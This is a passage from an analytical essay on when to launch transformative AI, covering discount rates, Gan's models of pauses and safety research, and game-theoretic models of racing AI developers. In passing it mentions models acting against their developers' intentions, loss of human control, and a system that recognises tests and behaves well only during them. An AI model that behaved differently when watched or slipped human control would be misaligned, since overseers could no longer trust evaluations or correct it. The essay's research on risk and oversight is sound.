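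The same reasoning lowers the minimum acceptable risk for the postponable part of the prize. At a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk for a wholly postponable prize is 23 percent only if life before the launch is negligible by comparison. It is 12 percent if each year after the launch would be worth twice as much as a year now. It is below 1 percent if each year would be worth the same, because impatience is no reason to hurry when the launch would lengthen life without improving it.

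### How patience changes a planner's choice

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study how patience affects a now-or-never choice. Their planner can either forgo transformative AI and have consumption grow by 1.75 percent a year, or build it and risk extinction for much faster growth. The results below are for 30 percent annual growth with AI. They depend heavily on θ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

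| | Discount rate of 3% | Discount rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, θ = 1 | 45% | 88% |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.08% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, θ = 1.5 | 196 years | 3,567 years |

When θ is 1, welfare rises with consumption without limit. A patient planner gives full weight to the enormous wealth that fast growth would eventually bring, and will take a large gamble to get it. When θ is 1.5, welfare has a ceiling, and even slow growth brings humanity close to it after a few centuries. AI then mostly gets people there sooner, which matters little to a patient planner. In the last row, where AI is certain to cause extinction at some later date, a patient planner cares more about the years lost after that date than an impatient one does.

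This planner can't wait for a safer launch, so the results aren't directly about timing. But Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety, which is closely related. With θ at 1 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would give up 87 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the figure is 98 percent. The same drop in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 69 percent when the alternative is never building AI. A more patient planner therefore accepts more risk when there is no other way to get the prize, but will also give up more for better odds when it can improve them, for example by waiting.

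### Whether later lives should count for less

The main argument against pure time preference is impartiality. Curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another if the patient and the circumstances are the same. Frank Ramsey, the economist and philosopher behind the equation, took this view in 1928, and many economists still do. At a discount rate of 3 percent, one death today counts for more than two million equally bad deaths 500 years from now, which would be hard to justify to the people alive then.

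Greaves gives another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and would not affect anyone else's welfare either way. It seems better for her to live later. Pure time preference can imply that her living later is worse, even though it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody.

Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate by arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them. He also thought complete impartiality would demand too much. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require the present generation to save more than two-thirds of its income for later generations, who will probably be richer anyway. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that future welfare can be just as valuable as present welfare even if no one has a duty to maximise the total.

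Their reply seems right, and it suggests that a limit on how much the living have to give up would protect them better than a discount rate. Such a limit could matter here. The 29-year wait that is best for a wholly postponable prize would deprive people now alive of more than a third of their expected remaining life in Bostrom's basic model, but of almost nothing on average if 0.8 percent of them died each year. A discount rate is also a clumsy way to favour one's own family. If a launch let people live for 1,400 years, today's children could be among those alive in the distant future, and a parent has no obvious reason to care less about a child's five-hundredth birthday than about a stranger's fiftieth.

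Another argument for discounting is technical. If the future is infinite, undiscounted totals may be infinite too, which would make them impossible to compare. Greaves notes Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small discount rate solves this problem. A rate that small would leave the timing results unchanged.

Others argue that people discount the future, as interest rates show, so perhaps democratic governments should too. But interest rates mostly reflect how people now alive trade off their own consumption at different dates. They also include expected growth, which the timing model has to leave out, and people not yet born have no influence on them.

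Nordhaus's more troubling objection is that very low discount rates have absurd consequences. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006) argues that Stern's call for immediate, sharp cuts in emissions depends decisively on a near-zero rate. Nordhaus imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will start to do damage in two centuries. According to a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, Stern's assumptions imply that removing it would be worth about $7 trillion today, or 15 percent of the world's yearly consumption. Nordhaus also worries that countries might start wars now to prevent nuclear proliferation a century ahead.

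This is a good reason to distrust policies that rely entirely on small effects in the distant future. It is a weaker objection to delaying a dangerous launch, because the catastrophe would happen at the launch and kill people now alive. In Bostrom's model, somebody facing a 50 percent risk should wait even at a discount rate of 5 percent, whether life afterwards would be as good as it is now, twice as good or ten times as good. The case for waiting decades to reduce a risk that is already fairly small, however, does rely on the distant future.

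### Which rate to use

Economists disagree widely about pure time preference. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed researchers who had published on discounting, and 180 of them recommended a rate. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. About 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less, and the highest answer was 8 percent. If the prize is wholly postponable, the median answer gives an acceptable risk of 5.4 percent and the mean gives 10 percent. Both are well above 0.9 percent but far below 19 percent.

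The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate, which also accounts for growing wealth. Their median was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) reports that philosophers also support 2 percent, although only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. But 2 percent would be the wrong value for ρ, because much of it reflects the expectation that people will be richer. Using it would give an acceptable risk of 17 percent.

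Uncertainty about the discount rate may be a reason to give the distant future more weight. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2007) doubted Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about the right one. He had earlier proposed averaging the weights that different rates give to a future benefit, instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 0 or 3 percent. A benefit 100 years away has a weight of 1 or 0.05, which averages about 0.52 and corresponds to a constant rate of 0.6 percent. For a benefit 1,000 years away, the corresponding rate is 0.07 percent. The effective rate keeps falling towards the lowest possible rate because the higher rates give very distant benefits almost no weight.

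If this method is right, the long run regains most of its importance. A steady future of a million years is worth a million years of welfare at a discount rate of zero and about 33 years of welfare at 3 percent. Even someone who gave the zero rate only a 1 percent chance of being correct would have an acceptable risk of about 1 percent for a wholly postponable prize, because nearly all of the expected value would come from that chance.

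But this result depends on comparing the rates by what a benefit is worth today. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that comparing them by what a cost or benefit would be worth at the future date gives the opposite result, with the effective rate rising towards the highest possible rate. Greaves says that neither method is obviously inferior. It also seems suspicious to let a moral view that one considers 99 percent likely to be wrong determine the launch date. Weitzman's argument should sway someone who takes a zero rate seriously, as many economists do, but is unlikely to persuade someone who finds that rate barely credible.

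## What a year of delay has to buy

Nearly every calculation so far assumes that the catastrophe probability, p, falls by 10 percent a year while humanity waits. If it doesn't fall at all, launching next year carries the same risk for a slightly smaller prize. The safety progress rate, s, is then zero, and the acceptable risk, L/(L + s), is 100 percent at any yearly loss rate L. Making the prize larger or more postponable doesn't change this.

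The only remaining reason to wait is to go on enjoying ordinary life. In Bostrom's basic model, the choice is then between launching now and never launching, a risk of up to 97 percent is acceptable, and a bigger prize favors launching.

If waiting does lower the risk, a year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers p by more than about L × (1 − p). With the loss rates used earlier, the required fall in percentage points is as follows:

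| Catastrophe probability today | All perishable | Nine-tenths postponable | All postponable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

If the prize is wholly perishable and the risk is 1 percent, a year of delay can't be worthwhile, because it would have to lower the risk by more than 1 percentage point. For a wholly postponable prize, the year only has to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the starting risk, so delay can be worthwhile even if safety research is slow. But delay always has to lower the risk by some amount, and some delays could raise it.

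### State risk and step risk

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state risk and step risk to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from a transition, such as creating the first superintelligent system, and doesn't build up with time.

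In the models so far, background risk is a state risk and p is a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay adds background risk and may also add step risks, because other dangerous technologies, each with its own step risk, may arrive in the meantime.

AI development involves both kinds of danger even before a launch. The longer a capable model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, which is a state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. A pause postpones these steps and slower development spreads them over more months, but existing models remain in use either way. Both therefore add state risk, and they don't reduce step risk unless people learn something in the extra time.

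### When faster progress is safer

State risk can be an argument for speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, before technology makes it safe. The total risk is 9.5 percent if the stage lasts 100 years, and 4.9 percent if faster progress shortens it to 50. If there is no safe stage ahead, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast progress is.

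In this model, faster progress never raises the total risk, and permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain. The paper adds that going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century.

They think a safe stage is plausible because a sensible society spends more on safety as it gets richer. Extra consumption matters less to richer people, and staying alive matters more. Risk then rises at first and falls later.

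The result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one counterexample, safety measures improve with calendar time, however fast technology advances. The yearly hazard after t years is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where a higher k means faster technological progress. If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If k is 1.5, the hazard adds up to infinity, and the chance of survival is zero. Advocates of slower AI development similarly fear that capabilities will speed up and safety research won't keep pace.

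Step risk also weakens the case for speed. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of causing disaster, running it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises step risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). They still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

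The safest speed of development could be above zero and still well below the present one, so 2PM, a business newsletter, isn't justified in inferring that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk. Delaying one technology by a few years is also very different from permanent stagnation in all of them. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay adds about half a percentage point of state risk, which is not much for safety research to outweigh.

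The argument from wealth also assumes that somebody chooses safety policy for society as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for extreme policy failures, and a race between AI developers could be such a failure.

### Gan's model of a paced take-off

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes both kinds of risk and research that can reduce them. In Gan's model, an AI company moving at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

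The monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained now keeps reducing the hazard of later models. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

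The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The group also judges that strict safety regulation would cut the probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to achieve the cut. That is 64 percent a year, far more than the 10 percent assumed in earlier sections.

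The value of a month is the reduction in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay brings. It equals the knowledge gained in a month, times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of standing still. At the start of the period this is

(0.086 × 1.386) − 0.002 = 0.117.

A decision-maker accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least as high as a hurdle. For somebody who loses a fraction L of the prize each year, the hurdle is about L/12. It is 0.0021 if the prize is wholly perishable and 0.00008 if it is wholly postponable. A month's value of 0.117 is more than 50 times even the higher hurdle, so the make-up of the prize doesn't affect the decision.

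The make-up matters if safety research is much weaker or the danger is much smaller. Gan mentions some forecasts well below 75 percent, including one of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and survey medians of 5 to 10 percent among AI researchers. The table scales all of Gan's hazards to a lower starting probability and gives the share of later hazard that a month of research must remove to make a pause at the start worthwhile.

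| Catastrophe probability at full speed | All perishable | Nine-tenths postponable | All postponable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

At a starting probability of 5 percent, someone with a postponable prize needs safety research to be only about a twelfth as productive for delay to be worthwhile as someone with a perishable prize does. At 75 percent the difference nearly disappears, because most of the loss from waiting for a postponable prize then comes from the danger of the existing model, and a bigger prize doesn't reduce that danger. In every case the required productivity is at most half what Gan assumes.

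### Learning first

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay. In the scenario, each of three companies must keep its hazard to no more than about 1.6 percent a month, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the combined limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

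One policy that can keep them is to learn first. The company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so matching the original speed takes only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest can stay on safety research.

This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that lowest tolerable level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss comes all at once, because they get no service for the first 30 months. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, even though the total loss seems small for such a large reduction in risk.

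### If the research achieves nothing

In the same scenario, slowing down is harmful if safety research produces no knowledge. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company takes the same steps but spends longer with dangerous models. Another proposal would make companies use older models for their AI research. With a lag of 21 months, this raises the probability by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

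However, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company restarts with four times as much and gets through the dangerous later stages faster. It finishes only about five months late. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is fairly safe, while the faster progress afterward removes 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability instead, because the company then waits with a much more dangerous model.

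This benefit depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that making the same progress faster adds no step risk. The assumption is easy to doubt, because people have less time to notice problems when progress is faster. If monthly step hazard grew with the square of speed and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the same pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points.

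Bostrom lists this stored-up compute, known as an overhang, among the ways a pause can backfire. Once the pause ended, AI might advance explosively in a world with no experience of weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

Under the learn-first policy, the same growth in compute helps because the company returns to its original speed and uses the extra compute for safety. If a moratorium simply expired, the company could use that compute to go faster instead, so the rules that apply after a pause matter as much as the pause itself.

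### An early pause or a late one

Under Gan's main assumptions, the best time to pause is at the start, when the existing model is least dangerous and new safety knowledge can protect every later step. If the company moves its capability compute into safety research during a 12-month pause, then resumes development at the original speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

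Bostrom recommends the opposite order in his multiphase model. Before full AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can experiment on the real system and use it to speed up their work. He therefore supposes that safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then slows to roughly its earlier rate for several years and finally becomes very slow, because researchers have solved the easiest problems.

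The formula L/(L + s) shows how this affects the launch date. As progress slows, the acceptable risk rises:

| Yearly fall in p | All perishable | Nine-tenths postponable | All postponable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 55% | 14% | 4.7% |

Suppose the burst of progress brings p down from 20 percent to 8 percent, after which p falls by only 10 percent a year. If the prize is wholly perishable, the pause should end then, because 8 percent is below the new acceptable risk of 19 percent. If the prize is wholly postponable, humanity should wait another 20 years.

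Bostrom usually finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years. In many of his scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner than the default, because people can then benefit from the rapid progress earlier. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues for pausing late because of the pattern of safety progress, but his argument for keeping the pause brief depends on his perishable prize and 3 percent discount rate.

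In Gan's model, even the case for pausing late requires fairly strong assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models, starting in month 2 is best, but barely better than starting at once. If both happen, the best start is in month 9, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

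Gan and Bostrom also make different assumptions about the danger of keeping a finished system without launching it. In Bostrom's model, researchers can study the system for months and the catastrophe can happen only at launch, although he considers a case in which other dangers double the death rate. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard of the final model at full speed is about 0.6 a month, so holding it for one month without advancing further would carry a risk of roughly 45 percent. That figure is for a model in use, and a well-contained one should be safer. A late pause makes sense only if researchers can contain the system while they study it.

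### Launching when the tests pass

In these models, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops that assumption in another version, where the probability of catastrophe when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing it equals the risk at that moment.

The seven values average 50 percent, which falls to 40 by the first test. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. Tests like these can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

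The best policy is therefore to let the launch date depend on test results. Systems that keep passing should launch early, usually within a year or two, and systems that keep failing should wait. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario Bostrom considers, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by making the launch safer. He notes that testing only helps if decision-makers are willing to act on a failed test. He also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to how dangerous it is. That would not hold for a system that could recognise a test and behave well during it.

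### How productive safety research is

The missing measurement Gan stresses is hard to make, partly because the catastrophe has never happened, so researchers can't count how often their work prevents it. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but to estimate the probability of catastrophe from that count, they must also judge how the model would behave outside those tests and whether the same methods would work on a stronger model.

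Amodei has argued that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number regulators can rely on. It is also unclear how much extra compute would help. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so increasing the compute for safety research twentyfold makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. AI systems that could do much of the research themselves might change that, provided people could tell good safety research from bad.

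Gan also tries ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how quickly it improves and how well old knowledge carries over. A pause that moves compute into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. A limit on monthly hazard lowers it by as much as 74 points in some versions but raises it by as much as 24 in others, because the limit sometimes delays development at a late and dangerous stage. The case for an early pause with safety research is therefore much firmer than any particular estimate of its effect.

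A pause can also make safety research less productive. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could produce safety theatre, in which paperwork crowds out work on the real risks. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and leave people less willing to accept one later, when it would achieve more.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the services lost to caution. If a regulator could show that the research works at least as well as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning first would be enough to keep both promises, and society would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

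## Rivals who will not wait

Nearly every calculation so far is based on one decision-maker choosing the launch date for everybody. In reality, several companies in more than one country are trying to build the same technology. Even if humanity as a whole can postpone the prize, no single developer may be able to, because a rival may take it during the wait and expose everyone to the risk anyway.

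Take the earlier example of a prize worth 1,000 units, a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, and a seven-year delay that would halve this probability but destroy 30 units. For a single decision-maker, waiting was worth 873 units and launching today 800. Now suppose two companies could each launch today. The first to launch wins 600 units, and the two companies split the other 400 equally, whoever wins. If they launch on the same day, each has an even chance of winning. One company's expected payoffs are:

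| | Rival waits seven years | Rival launches today |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits seven years | 437 | 160 |
| Company launches today | 640 | 400 |

Each company does better by launching, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and expect 400 units, although both could have had 437.

The rivals contest 600 units of the prize and share the other 400. An agreement to wait would hold by itself only if the contested part were at most 91 units, or about 9 percent of the prize. If the prize were far larger, the 30 lost units would hardly matter, but the contested part could still be no more than 12.5 percent. A bigger prize does little to make rivals patient unless they share most of the extra value.

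Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can lead developers to give up safety for speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added market structure and found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. In both models, each developer chooses only once, so none can watch a rival and respond. Results from later models differ greatly depending on whether developers can respond to their rivals.

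### What makes up a racing company's hurdle

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan adds rivals to the scenario from his single-company model. A catastrophe at any of N companies destroys them all. Otherwise, every company keeps a stake worth B, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early helps.

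A company that arrives a month later loses a fraction ρ of its expected payoff through discounting, where ρ is now a monthly rate. It loses a further κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)] because it is less likely to win. In return, its own development becomes safer. But it causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone brings it only one Nth of the value of a month. It will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least N times its losses:

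racing hurdle = Nρ + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

If a common rule delays every company by a month, no company's odds of winning change. Together, the companies get the full value of the month and lose only ρ, so the delay is worthwhile for them if that value exceeds ρ. The size of the prize cancels out, as it did in Binder's model, because Π + NB multiplies the value of every possible speed equally.

Gan sets N at 3, ρ at 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year), κ at 0.075, and Π at three times B. With these values, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of a one-in-three chance. The hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 8.3 percent a month for a racing company. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing company's hurdle. The rest is ordinary discounting, tripled because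 the company counts only a third of the hazard.

Changing the prize in Gan's formula gives the following:

| | Π | B | Racing hurdle, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 3 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Contested prize doubled | 6 | 1 | 10.8% |
| Each company's stake doubled | 3 | 2 | 5.8% |
| Both doubled | 6 | 2 | 8.3% |
| Half of the contested prize shared out equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5% |

The make-up of the prize matters for a company too, but the company may be unable to postpone parts that humanity can. Leadership of the AI industry might be worth as much in ten years as it is now, in which case humanity would lose nothing by postponing it, but a company that waited ten years would probably lose it to somebody else. In Gan's baseline, a racing company loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff from a month's delay, or about 33 percent a year. At that loss rate, if p fell by 10 percent a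 year, the formula L/(L + s) would give an acceptable risk of 76 percent, compared with 22 percent for the industry as a whole.

The long-run future of civilisation barely affects a company's commercial calculation, so it matters only if the people in charge care about it. If they would value that future equally whoever won, it acts like a larger B and makes them more patient, but if they think it will go well only if their own side wins, it acts like a larger Π and makes them hurry.

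### Racing and common rules in numbers

Gan's main results, for the same dangerous period as in the single-company model, are as follows:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
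| Three companies, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after 69 months that share is larger than a company's entire starting stock of compute.

Removing the contest closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but that somewhat overstates the contest's role, because the share depends on which problem is fixed first. If each company first had to count the full hazard of its own research, the probability would fall from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two problems make each other worse, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs a safety gain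 three times as large before it will give up any of its lead.

These results rest on the same judgments as the single-company model, including the 18 months and the 75 percent. Gan then infers the strength of the contest, κ, from the companies' assumed speed, choosing the value at which racing companies put half their compute into research. Each company must pick one research share for the whole period and keep safety research at 5 percent of compute. The common rule maximises the companies' joint value, so it leaves out the public's benefit from earlier AI and its loss in a catastrophe.

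The case for a common rule also holds when the risk is well below 75 percent. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month and a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. At 10 percent, Gan can't reproduce the assumed race, because a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent. That is less than the 0.75 percent a company would require even with no prize for winning, so the companies would go faster than the scenario assumes. But it is more than the common hurdle of 0.25 percent, so they would still be better off slowing down together.

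Racing companies offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the probability back up to 66 percent. Binder worried that safety techniques might make a launch more dangerous by tempting impatient governments. In Gan's higher-productivity cases, speeding up cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain, so the research is still well worth doing.

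Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the companies to the same pace as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole industry's frontier. But real open-source releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign rivals. A company that publishes a discovery only after using it for several months still has a reason to race for the next one.

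### Whether a shared catastrophe holds anyone back

One might expect rivals to stop racing once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. He considers two players, such as the United States and China, and a launch that would give the winner nearly everything. If the launch goes wrong, both players bear the same loss, C. With a prize of V and a launch cost of I, launching first is worth

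(1 − p)V − pC − I,

while letting the rival launch first is worth −pC. The expected loss, pC, appears on both sides and cancels out. Launching first is better whenever (1 − p)V > I, no matter how large C is.

For example, let V be 100, I be 10 and p be 20 percent:

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Launch first | Let the rival launch first | Nobody launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
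| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 |

Launching first is always 70 units better than letting the rival do it, even where both players would much prefer that nobody launched. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe makes it wider. The size of the possible loss was the reason to wait when the alternative was a later launch, but it doesn't affect the choice between launching now and letting a rival launch today.

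It can even become a reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own launch would carry a 20 percent risk and its rival's 25 percent, the player gains another 5 percent of C by going first. That is 50 units when C is 1,000 and 500 units when C is 10,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The players most worried about a catastrophe and most confident in their own precautions then have the strongest reason to race.

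Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that enough risk restrains rivals. In their model, two firms see each other's capabilities and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or pace, which means keeping capability level with safety and running no risk. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at top speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

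If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for the risk, so permanent pacing breaks down. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival's path stays the same. If the hazard is above it, permanent racing breaks down, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together but neither wants to pace alone, so either outcome can last.

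Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, and a year of top-speed development roughly doubles a firm's own profits and cuts its rival's by about 40 percent (α = 0.7 and β = 0.5). The cutoffs are then 0.10 and 0.35 a year. Spreading the catastrophe probabilities from Gan's scenarios evenly over 18 months gives a rough idea of what these mean:

| Catastrophe probability over 18 months | Average yearly hazard | What can last |
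|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | Racing |
| 25% | 0.19 | Racing or pacing |
| 75% | 0.92 | Pacing |

Making all profits ten times larger changes neither cutoff. Faster profit growth raises both, so it takes a greater risk to restrain firms in a booming industry. Surprisingly, pacing is easier to sustain when a rival's progress hurts a firm more, because two racing firms then gain less from racing. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety at the start, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

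The two models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival's launch is coming anyway and can't be undone, so holding back does nothing to prevent a catastrophe and gives up the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone determines the risk, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until its rival catches up. The rival may then slow down too. A firm that loses the lead also still earns profits and can retake the lead later.

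Tan makes a similar point about a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. He says they consider rivals deciding whether to start a race, while he considers a race already under way. His cancellation follows from simple arithmetic if the rival is certain to launch, but that assumption is open to question. It might fit the last weeks before a launch that would give one side decisive control. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the years of commercial competition before that, when companies release many models and can still change course.

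### How soon rivals find out

Between the two cutoffs, firms keep pacing because each expects that speeding up would make the other start racing. This threat works poorly if a firm can build up a lead in secret, and AI companies often have internal models stronger than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore include in their analysis a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model.

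In the example above, with profits discounted at 30 percent a year, pacing can survive a lag of up to 12 months if the hazard is 0.15 a year, but only about 5 months if it is 0.12. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Outside evaluators who report on internal models would therefore matter most when the risk is serious but not overwhelming.

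In a related model, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they develop the technology only up to a definite limit. If detection is slow, they may race until disaster strikes. But when firms are also unsure whether their rival would ever stop, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. This temptation disappears once detection is fast enough.

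Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from a launch, because each can see that the other is no immediate threat. Near the end, monitoring could make the race more dangerous, since a country that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In Gan's model, sharing half of the contested prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent without limiting anyone's speed. But a promise to share would have to be credible, and a winner with decisive power over everyone else might not keep it.

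### The pacing proposals of 2026

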